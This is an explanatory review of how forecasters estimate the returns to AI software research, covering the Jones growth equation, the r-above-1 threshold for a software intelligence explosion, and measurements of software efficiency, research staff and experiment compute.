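# How much past AI software progress came from researchers and how much from growing compute

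## What is being estimated and why the split of credit matters

AI systems get better for two main reasons. Developers give them more computing power, or "compute", and researchers improve the software, which includes the models' architecture, the training methods and data, and the techniques for getting useful work out of a finished model. Software progress has been fast, but its causes are hard to separate because the number of people working on AI software and the compute available to test their ideas grew quickly over the same years. How much of the progress came from the researchers and how much from the compute is an unsettled empirical question.

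The answer matters most to forecasters who ask what happens when AI systems do AI research themselves. That change is under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. If AI systems come to do all of the research, each software improvement yields more or better AI researchers, who then find the next improvement sooner. A software intelligence explosion happens if this loop keeps accelerating while the stock of hardware stays fixed. The loop could also peter out, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Which happens depends on how much extra software progress extra research produces, and forecasters estimate that from the history of human research.

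### Software efficiency, research labor and experiment compute

The calculation needs three quantities, and a bakery has a rough equivalent of each.

*Software efficiency*, written A, is the amount of AI performance that a unit of compute yields. A doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same performance with half the compute. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, illustrate this with Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers updated it often between 2013 and 2024, and a newer version needs less computing time than an older one to play equally well. New abilities are harder to fit into this definition, because an older system might lack them however much compute it used. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count a new capability as one doubling of A if it raises the cognitive output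 of AI systems as much as a doubling of efficiency would have.

*Research labor*, L, is the thinking and engineering that goes into better software. In the bakery, the bakers supply it by thinking up changes to the recipe, trying them and judging the results. At an AI company, people supply it by choosing what to test, writing the code and interpreting the results, as do any AI systems that do the same work.

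*Experiment compute*, K, is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. An AI company runs experiments on some of its chips and uses others for the final training run of a new model or to serve users, just as the bakery keeps a few ovens for trial loaves and bakes bread for customers in the rest. If a company has many good researchers but little experiment compute, they have to wait to test their ideas, like bakers sharing one trial oven.

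### The equation

The standard equation for problems of this kind comes from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced it because earlier models, in which a bigger research effort meant permanently faster growth, did not fit the record of industrialized economies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, took the approach to individual industries and products, and found for instance that the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For AI software, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses this form:

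growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The left side is proportional growth, so a constant value means that software efficiency doubles at regular intervals.

E is research input, meaning whatever goes into finding new ideas. An economist can define it as researchers, spending, or some mixture of labor and equipment, and much of the dispute over AI is about which definition to use.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling research input doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", which happens when two teams chase the same idea or a new hire can do little until someone else has finished. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of many earlier estimates, by Sequeira and Neves, that found fairly strong losses of this sort.

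The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A high A means that researchers have already made many of the available improvements. Each doubling of A cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by half if β is 1, and by about 30 percent if β is 0.5. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model.

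That leaves θ, a constant that sets the overall speed. It has no bearing on whether progress accelerates or slows down.

The ratio of λ to β does matter. Suppose research input and software efficiency are each growing at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so A^(−β) · E^λ must be constant too, which means A rises in proportion to E^(λ/β). That exponent is the *returns to research*, r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If r is 2, doubling research input eventually makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, research input must double twice to double efficiency once.

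### Why everything turns on whether r is above 1

Now let AI systems do all of the research. Research input is then the amount of thinking that the available chips can produce by running AI researchers, and it rises with software efficiency: when A doubles, the same chips run twice as many of them. Epoch AI writes this as E = c · A, where c is the compute that runs the AI researchers and stays fixed. With c · A in place of E, the equation becomes

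growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

A is the only variable on the right side. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, every gain lowers the growth rate and progress slows, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. If the two are equal, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. Since λ > β is the same condition as r > 1, forecasters can ask whether r is above or below 1.

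Chan and colleagues separate two cases in the step from A to E. If better software lets AI systems run on less compute, a developer can run more copies on the same chips, and E rises in proportion to A more or less by definition. If better software lets systems be trained with less compute, the developer gets a more capable system but no extra copies. Keeping E proportional to A then requires assuming that twice the training efficiency is worth twice the researchers, which Chan and colleagues concede is open to question. The assumption could be wrong in either direction. For example, many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one, in which case capability gains would be worth more than the proportional rule implies.

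Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop without algebra. In their example, one AI researcher runs on a fixed amount of hardware and writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month. The pace of progress then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. The table shows one case in which each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last and another in which it needs 1.5 times as many.

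| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (tripling) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both versions. When the requirement goes 2, 6, 18, the difficulty triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. When the requirement grows by a factor of 1.5, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The intervals (2 months, 1.5, about 1.1 and so on) then add up to eight months, at which point the arithmetic implies infinitely efficient software. The dividing line is a requirement that exactly doubles each time (2, 4, 8), which keeps every doubling at two months.

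The example uses the equation with λ = 1, which means that nobody duplicates anyone else's work. The number of papers needed per doubling then grows by a factor of 2^β from one doubling to the next. Tripling corresponds to β ≈ 1.58 and r ≈ 0.63, while growth by a factor of 1.5 corresponds to β ≈ 0.58 and r ≈ 1.7.

Efficiency will not become infinite, because there must be some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches that limit, as do Chan and colleagues. Nobody knows where the limit is, so a value above 1 today supports a forecast that progress will accelerate for a while, but doesn't show how long the acceleration will last.

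A value of r below 1 also does not guarantee slow progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and AI researchers achieve their first doubling in one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress is slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3 and the first doubling also takes a month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but forecasting how fast it will be also requires knowing the starting speed.

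The starting speed is not enough either, because the growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β, and r gives only their ratio. If λ is 1.4 and β is 1, then r is 1.4 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 32 percent. If both numbers are halved, r is still 1.4, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only about 15 percent.

### The objection from growing compute

The forecast is about a world in which the stock of compute is fixed and only research labor grows. But forecasters usually estimate r by dividing the past growth of software efficiency by the past growth in the number of researchers, and the compute available for experiments was growing fast over the same years. If part of the progress depended on that compute, this method credits researchers with gains they would not have made without it, and the estimate is too high for a world with fixed compute.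 Because both grew together, forecasters cannot work out from these growth rates alone how much software would have improved if only the number of researchers had grown.

The people who made the estimates raised this problem themselves. Epoch AI warned in 2024 that its simple model treats cognitive labor as the only driver of efficiency. It said that experiments probably play a big part in practice, and that if so, the model overstates the case for runaway software progress. It also noted that hardware and software had improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms. For these reasons, it did not treat its results as strong evidence that software could accelerate by itself. In the paper behind that analysis, Erdil and colleagues list the growth of experiment compute among the inputs that an estimate based on researcher numbers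 may miss.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the loop, and they devoted a section to the problem. They wrote that perhaps growing hardware was the key enabler and most of the software gains would stop without it. They offered several reasons why AI researchers might find ways around a shortage of compute, but still halved their best guess for r, to a range of about 0.5 to 2, which includes the threshold. Both also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared a year and a half later and still lists the problem as unresolved. That paper states that estimates from a period of rapid compute growth are biased upward.

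The direction is hard to dispute, at least if experiments matter at all. The size of the error is another matter.

Part of the confusion is that the letter r is used for two different quantities. Bloom and colleagues measure research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, so their returns describe what happens when all inputs grow together. Chan and colleagues use the same letter for the effect of more labor alone, and point out that this number must be lower. It is clearer to use r only for the case in which all research inputs double. The number of times software efficiency doubles when research labor doubles and experiment compute does not grow can then be called *returns to labor at fixed compute*. Once experiments are counted as an input, the threshold of 1 applies to the returns to labor at fixed compute, because labor is the only input that the loop increases.

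Suppose that over some period the number of researchers doubled twice and software efficiency doubled four times. If the researchers get all the credit, each doubling of their number produced two doublings of efficiency, so the returns to labor are 2, well above the threshold of 1. If growing compute accounts for two of the four efficiency doublings, the returns to labor at fixed compute are exactly 1. If compute accounts for three, the returns are 0.5, and a feedback loop that looked explosive would slow down from the start.

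## Measuring software progress, research staff and experiment compute

To replace those invented doublings with real ones, a forecaster has to know how fast software efficiency, research labor and experiment compute have each grown. The usual measure is the *log growth rate*, g, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year. Doubling every year gives a g of 0.69, tripling gives 1.10 and growing tenfold gives 2.30. Log rates are useful because dividing one by another gives a ratio of doublings. If software efficiency grows at 1.10 while the number of researchers grows at 0.55, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of researchers.

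All three rates are hard to measure, and software efficiency is the hardest.

### Software efficiency

Researchers infer software efficiency by comparing AI models of different ages. If a 2022 model needed 90 units of training compute to reach a certain test score and a 2024 model reached the same score with 10, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. The comparison needs a release date, a score and a compute figure for each model. Outsiders often don't know the compute figure, and most tests stop being useful within a year or two because new models get nearly everything right.

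The simplest method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. There are usually only a handful of such models, so the line can be very inaccurate. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives an extreme example. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

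The share of progress attributed to software also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. As Epoch AI pointed out about an early study of image recognition, an easy target makes software look unimportant, because old models could have reached it with a little more compute. With a hard target, old models might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to software.

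A second method fits an equation that relates performance to compute and date across many models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of about 3 a year, or a log rate of about 1.0. Many later calculations start from this log rate, often rounded to 1.1.

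This estimate is now dated, and it is uncertain. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses gains from later stages such as training models to reason. The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which is false. According to the Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

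A newer estimate deals with the problem of short-lived tests by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests to fit a single scale on which each model has a capability and each test a difficulty. Two models' capabilities can then be compared even if the models have no test in common. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

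To get from capability to efficiency, they used the equation

C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its software. The number k says how much capability extra compute buys. It is hard to estimate from models in general, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so either could explain their higher scores. (The same tangle, one level up, is what makes it hard to divide the credit between researchers and experiment compute.) The solution was to look within families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Inside a family the software is constant, so differences in capability must come from compute.

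The average k across three such families was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This is the central estimate, and it equals a log rate of about 1.8 a year.

The weak point is k, which comes from three families of four models each. The first two families give rates of 5 and 4 times a year, while the third, Llama 3.1, gives 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean no software progress. The central estimate rises to 9 times a year if one tracks the models with the best software at each date rather than the most capable models.

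The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a trend line to the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and estimates progress at 16 to 60 times a year, including later stages of training. Part of that speed comes from catching up, which means reaching a level of capability that another model has already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example described in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Catch-up rates are a poor measure of A here because a software intelligence explosion requires the frontier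 to move, and a developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of the *Rosetta Stone* estimate because compute spent outside the final training run could distort the measured relationship between training compute and capability.

Newer models may also do well on tests because developers trained them with those tests in mind. That would inflate every estimate that relies on recent scores, by an unknown amount. After considering these problems, the Epoch AI essay estimates software progress at about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and warns that the answer might be different on another day.

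### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

The discussion so far covers the compute needed to train a model. Running the trained model, called inference, also takes compute, and software progress there can be faster or slower than in training. The feedback loop depends directly on inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run.

Developers can trade training efficiency for inference efficiency by training a small model for much longer than they would if they only wanted to minimize training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Training budgets were growing fast enough to cover this, so inference could become much cheaper without anyone finding a better algorithm.

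Direct data on inference compute are scarce, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices instead in *The Price of Progress*. They collected the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, calculated the cost of running the model on a test, and estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell by a factor of about 5 a year.

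Prices also fall because chips improve and because sellers accept thinner profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so that competition should keep the price near cost. This left a factor of 4.6. To remove the effect of better chips, they assumed that hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year. The result is 3.22 times a year, a log rate of 1.17, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75 times. (The title of their hardware source speaks of performance per dollar *rising* by 30 percent, which is a slightly smaller change. With that correction the result would be about 3.5.)

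The estimate depends heavily on restricting the sample to the 35 data points for best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all 72 data points for open-weight models, the factor is 0.85, so the hardware-adjusted cost of a given score rose slightly. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers of the other models were aiming at things this test doesn't capture, such as speed. That is reasonable, but the estimate should have wide error bars because the result disappears when the sample doubles.

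*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists rates of 3 times a year for both training and inference alongside a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. These rates are for different things over different periods, so they could agree by accident.

Forecasters who need one number have to combine the training and inference estimates. Eth and Davidson estimated a doubling time of about 8 months for training and about 4 for inference, and used 6 months for both, which is a log rate of 1.4 per year. Their inference figure came from prices that also reflected cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the 1.17 from inference prices and splits the rest equally among three training estimates: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for language models counting only gains that don't depend on the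 size of the training run. The weighted average is 0.92. It would be about 1.1 without the 0.09, which rests on an argument about scale that needs separate discussion.

### Research labor

Research labor should be easier, since one can count people. The difficulty is deciding which people.

One way to measure research labor is to count published papers. Ho and Whitfill did this for language models in a 2025 analysis that Tadepalli draws on, using a database of natural language processing papers. A paper count gives more weight to researchers who produce more. It also depends on publishing habits, so if researchers split the same work into more papers, measured labor grows even if they do no more work. And it misses most of the work inside AI companies, where many people train models without publishing anything about it.

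Counting each author once a year removes the effect of splitting work into more papers, but a student who helped with one figure counts as much as someone who did research full-time all year. The count also rises if author lists get longer, and it still misses researchers at companies that don't publish.

The third option is company headcount. Tadepalli reports a log growth rate of 0.85, or about 2.3 times a year, for OpenAI's staff since late 2022, from Ho and Whitfill, and 0.88 for AI laboratories in general, from Davidson and colleagues (2026). The two rates are close, but Ho and Whitfill also describe AI companies as "almost doubling" their staff each year, which would be a log rate of at most 0.69. Headcount also includes people who sell products or handle contracts, so it grows faster than research labor if a company hires them faster than researchers as its business grows.

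Headcount gives newcomers and veterans equal weight. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff and the new people get half as much done as the old ones. Research labor has then grown by 50 percent, a log rate of 0.41, while headcount has grown at a log rate of 0.69. Headcount overstates labor growth only if average experience is falling, which fast hiring alone does not necessarily cause. If a company grows at a steady log rate of g per year and nobody leaves, average time at the company stays at 1/g years, which is five years at a g of 0.2 and about 14 months at 0.85. But when a company speeds up from 0.2 to 0.85, average experience drops for several years, and headcount overstates the growth of labor during that period.

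A bigger problem is that OpenAI's models also draw on research from universities and other companies. Residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network and are now standard in language models, came from work on computer vision. Counting papers on language or staff at OpenAI would miss that work.

Leaving out academia probably makes the returns to research look too low. Tadepalli puts the growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector at about 23 percent a year, a log rate of 0.21, which is a quarter of the rate at OpenAI. If half of the useful research input came from OpenAI's staff and half from the wider sector, the combined input would initially grow at a log rate of about 0.53, rather than the 0.85 for OpenAI alone. Labor growth is the denominator in the estimate of r, so a lower growth rate gives a higher r.

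How much weight to give outside research depends on how useful it is. Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from academia may count for less because nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models. If so, the right figure is closer to the company's own headcount. Labor growth could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and better counting won't narrow that range much because the disagreement is over whose work mattered.

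All of these counts leave out the people who write and check training data, who aren't on any company's research staff. AI companies spend billions of dollars on this data, much of it from outside suppliers, and the Epoch AI essay argues that better data may account for most recent software progress. If spending on data grew faster than headcount, headcount understates the growth of the labor behind software progress, and the estimate of r will be too high.

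### Experiment compute

The usual figure for the growth of compute is 3.7 times a year, or 1.3 in natural log units. Ho and Whitfill took it from OpenAI's annual spending on compute between 2022 and 2025. It differs from the growth of experiment compute in two ways, one that makes it too high and one that makes it too low.

First, it is measured in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing power each year. If OpenAI's costs followed the general hardware trend, its computing power grew at a rate of about 1.6.

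The other difference is that OpenAI's compute spending covers more than experiments. The best public breakdown is still the one for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on compute for research and development, of which only about $500 million, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. Epoch AI started from press reports of total compute costs and subtracted its estimate of the cost of the final runs, so any error in that estimate carries over into the remainder, which includes experiment compute.

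Epoch AI lists Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 as $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for compute for serving users. About 60 percent of compute spending therefore went to research and development, but the figures do not separate experiments from final training runs. They come from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

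Estimates depend much more on the growth of experiment compute than on its level. Total compute spending would track that growth if experiments had always taken the same share of it, but some evidence suggests that the share has been changing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. That is a log rate of 0.59, less than half of 1.3. The comparison covers a single year and relies on a projection, but it suggests that total spending can be a bad guide when a company is adding users quickly. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI, but that figure isn't broken down to show how much will go to experiments.

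### AI systems as research labor

All the labor figures above count only people. They leave out the work that AI systems now do, which includes most of the coding at Anthropic.

Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff while the share of research done by AI systems rises from zero to a third. If each person still does as much work as before, people do twice the original amount, which is two thirds of the new total, so total research labor has tripled. A forecaster who used headcount would record a log growth of 0.69 instead of 1.10 and would credit each researcher with too much progress.

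Applying this correction to a real company would require knowing what share of its research AI systems do. The share of code they write doesn't measure this, because coding is only one part of research, and perhaps the part that AI systems took over first. Anthropic has tried to measure the share across all its model development work. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted that work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI systems have taken it over. But it has published only totals, without the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the ratings or work out what they imply for labor.

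AI labor also makes the compute figures harder to interpret, because AI researchers run on chips. When a company uses its own models to write and test code, the cost can be recorded as research and development compute. That compute does the work of staff, so it belongs with labor, but a forecaster who uses the total will count it as experiment compute. None of the spending breakdowns above separates the two. Tadepalli avoids this problem by modeling only the compute that runs AI researchers, but this leaves out experiment compute.

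For now this is mainly a problem for estimates that use recent data. In early 2025 AI systems wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so headcount was a fair measure of labor before then. Tadepalli assumes that AI systems did only a small share of the research during the period the staff data cover. That assumption is safe for 2023 and 2024 but gets harder to defend with each later month. Ending the data in early 2025 mostly avoids the problem, but it leaves out the period with the best information on prices and spending.

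### The rates side by side

The rates below come from different periods, which introduces error. A common calculation divides the rate of software progress from 2012 to 2023 by the rate of staff growth since late 2022, which is only right if both rates were constant. One reason to doubt this is that Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, though their capability scale doesn't show how much of that speedup came from software. Tadepalli acknowledges the same mismatch in periods between the staff data and the inference prices.

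Ranges in parentheses are the sources' own, converted to logs where necessary.

| What was growing | Period | Log growth rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software efficiency** | | | |
| Training, text prediction | 2012–2023 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7) | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| Training, many tests combined | models up to 2025 | 1.8 (0 to 3.9) | Ho and colleagues, 2025 |
| Training, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 2.8 to 4.1 | MIRI |
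| Inference, from prices | April 2024–November 2025 | 1.17 (0.43 to 1.91) | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Weighted average of four estimates | mixed | 0.92 (0.42 to 2.02) | Tadepalli |
| **Research labor** | | | |
| OpenAI staff | since late 2022 | 0.85 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| AI laboratory staff | since late 2022 | 0.88 | Davidson and colleagues, in Tadepalli |
| Research and engineering staff, whole sector | not stated | 0.21 | Tadepalli |
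| **Compute spending** | | | |
| OpenAI, all uses | 2022–2025 | 1.3 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| OpenAI, research and development only | 2024–2025 (projected) | 0.59 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, all uses | 2025–2026 (committed) | 1.1 | Epoch AI |

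## Estimating returns from researcher growth alone

The usual way to estimate r from these rates is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers. This is correct only if progress has settled into steady growth and researchers are the only research input that matters.

### From the equation to a ratio

The Jones equation sets the growth rate of A equal to θ · A^(−β) · E^λ. Write g_A for the growth rate of software efficiency and g_E for the growth rate of research input. Growth in research input pushes the right side up at a rate of λ · g_E, while growth in software efficiency pulls it down at a rate of β · g_A. The pace of progress therefore changes at the rate

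growth rate of g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side is zero. Then λ · g_E equals β · g_A, and

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

The constant θ and the level of A have dropped out, so a forecaster needs only two growth rates. But E includes every kind of research input, and nobody has a good data series for it. The labor-only estimate therefore uses the growth rate of the number of researchers, g_L, in place of the growth rate of E.

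For language models, Ho and Whitfill use 1.1 for software efficiency and 0.85 for OpenAI's staff. They treat compute as an input too, but a forecaster who leaves it out gets

1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29

At these rates, software efficiency doubles every 7.6 months and staff every 9.8 months, so each doubling of staff comes with about 1.3 doublings of efficiency. That is above 1, the threshold above which progress would accelerate if labor were the only input and AI systems did all of it.

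The margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the rates. Even if the staff figure is exactly right, the 95 percent interval for software progress in text prediction, 0.6 to 1.7, gives a ratio between 0.7 and 2.0. Tadepalli's average of 0.92 gives a ratio of 1.08. Dividing 1.1 by 0.21, the growth of research staff across the whole sector, gives more than 5.

### When growth is not steady

The ratio is a wrong estimate of r if the pace of progress is changing. If progress is slowing, λ · g_E must be smaller than β · g_A, so the true r is lower than the ratio. If progress is speeding up, the true r is higher.

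The error can be large in a young field. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and a research team grows at a log rate of 0.1 a year. Software efficiency starts out growing at a log rate of 1 a year. Over the first five years it rises by a factor of about 7.5, an average log rate of 0.40 a year, and dividing by 0.1 gives an estimated r of 4. Over the next five years the same calculation gives 1.8. The estimate approaches 1 only after decades. Most of the early progress comes from the people who were there from the start, but dividing the growth rates counts it as a result of the team's growth.

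One remedy is to count all the research ever done in a field instead of the research done each year. Eth and Davidson define r this way, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, this gives the right answer, 1. The two definitions agree when growth is steady, because cumulative effort then grows as fast as annual effort. But a forecaster using cumulative effort has to estimate how much research people did before the data begin.

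For language models, Ho and Whitfill assume constant growth, although they consider the evidence for it quite weak. They suggest that models trained to reason may have sped up software progress. If so, the ratio would be too low, assuming that the number of researchers grew steadily and that labor was the only input. The speedup could also have come from compute.

### Estimates for other kinds of software

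Most published values of r for software come from Erdil and colleagues, who studied five areas. For the chess engine Stockfish they had a detailed record of progress. For the other four they had only an average rate of improvement over several years:

- In computer vision, the efficiency of training doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022.
- In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the amount of experience needed for a given performance halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019.
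- SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Their efficiency doubled every 2 years from 1997 to 2018.
- Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Its efficiency doubled every 6.3 years from 1998 to 2018.

They measured research input in these four areas by using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, to count the different people who had published on each. They also reanalyzed Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy, where A is total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labor and capital combined.

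| Area | Research input | Ratio of growth rates | Fuller estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
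| US economy | research spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, if λ is positive |

The ranges for the first four rows are 90 percent intervals. Bloom and colleagues' own figure for the US economy is 0.32, with λ assumed to be 1.

All the software estimates are well above the figure for the economy, and four of the five are above 1. Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. It is high because the number of authors grew slowly, by roughly 8 percent a year judging from the table's ratio, and not because the software improved quickly. Erdil and colleagues also inferred the rate of improvement by combining a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The result therefore assumes that software and hardware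 improved at the same rate.

Of these five areas, computer vision is the closest to today's AI systems, and Eth and Davidson give it the most weight. But the computer vision figure measures training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends most directly on how much compute it takes to run AI researchers. The reinforcement learning figure measures a third quantity, how much experience a system needs.

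Eth and Davidson also make a rougher estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on problems with large datasets. The numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014, so the ratio of algorithmic improvement to workforce growth is about 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate. Most programmers don't work on new algorithms, and hardware improved enormously over those decades.

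### What one average growth rate can reveal

The method can produce an estimate with a 90 percent interval from a single growth rate because it is Bayesian. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over the unknown numbers, called a prior, and then gives more weight to the values that make the observed data likely.

Erdil and colleagues chose a very wide prior that gave λ and β each a 90 percent chance of lying between about 0.08 and 12.7, which implies a range for r from 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, one observation narrowed the range for r to between 0.82 and 2.42.

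This estimate rules out extreme values of r. The ratio in the table implies that the number of computer vision authors grew at a log rate of about 0.64 a year. If r were 20, software efficiency in steady growth would have risen at a log rate of nearly 13, a factor of several hundred thousand a year, but the actual rate was 0.92.

But the interval only covers uncertainty about the numbers in the equation. One observation is not enough to test whether the equation fits or whether authors are the right input. The method also can't show that researchers caused the progress, because the prior allows only positive values of λ and so assumes that more researchers mean faster progress. Someone who doubts any of these assumptions should be less certain about r than the interval suggests.

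The Bayesian estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are very close to the simple ratios, but this only weakly confirms them. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which steady growth in both software and researchers was the typical outcome, and in steady growth r equals the ratio. They warn that this choice significantly affects the results.

### Why λ and β are hard to separate

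If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so halving both exponents would fit equally well. Estimating each exponent separately requires periods when research input jumped or stalled while software efficiency stayed on its earlier trend, and such periods are rare.

In computer vision, for example, the 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0 and the interval for β from 0.22 to 4.1, both far wider in proportion than the interval for r. The median for λ is above 1 in all four areas, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, and it conflicts with the evidence that researchers duplicate each other's work. They hope the ratio is still reliable. Even if it is, a forecaster needs another source for λ to estimate how quickly progress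 would accelerate.

A longer record helps less when research input and productivity rise almost in parallel. In the data on the US economy, which cover every year from 1948 to 2014, the two have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this series is worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

The data also could not rule out that research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Even in the standard case that economists cite, the belief that researchers raise productivity therefore has to rest on other evidence. The same difficulty arises for AI software, where the records are much shorter and computing power was growing as well.

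### Counting papers for language models

None of these estimates covers language models. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to three fields, including language models. They measured research input by the number of papers instead of the number of authors. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It is highest for language models, the only field for which they report a 90 percent interval entirely above 1. All the central estimates are below 3, since they note that dividing them by three would bring each below 1. The intervals are very wide and overlap heavily, so the ranking of the fields is uncertain.

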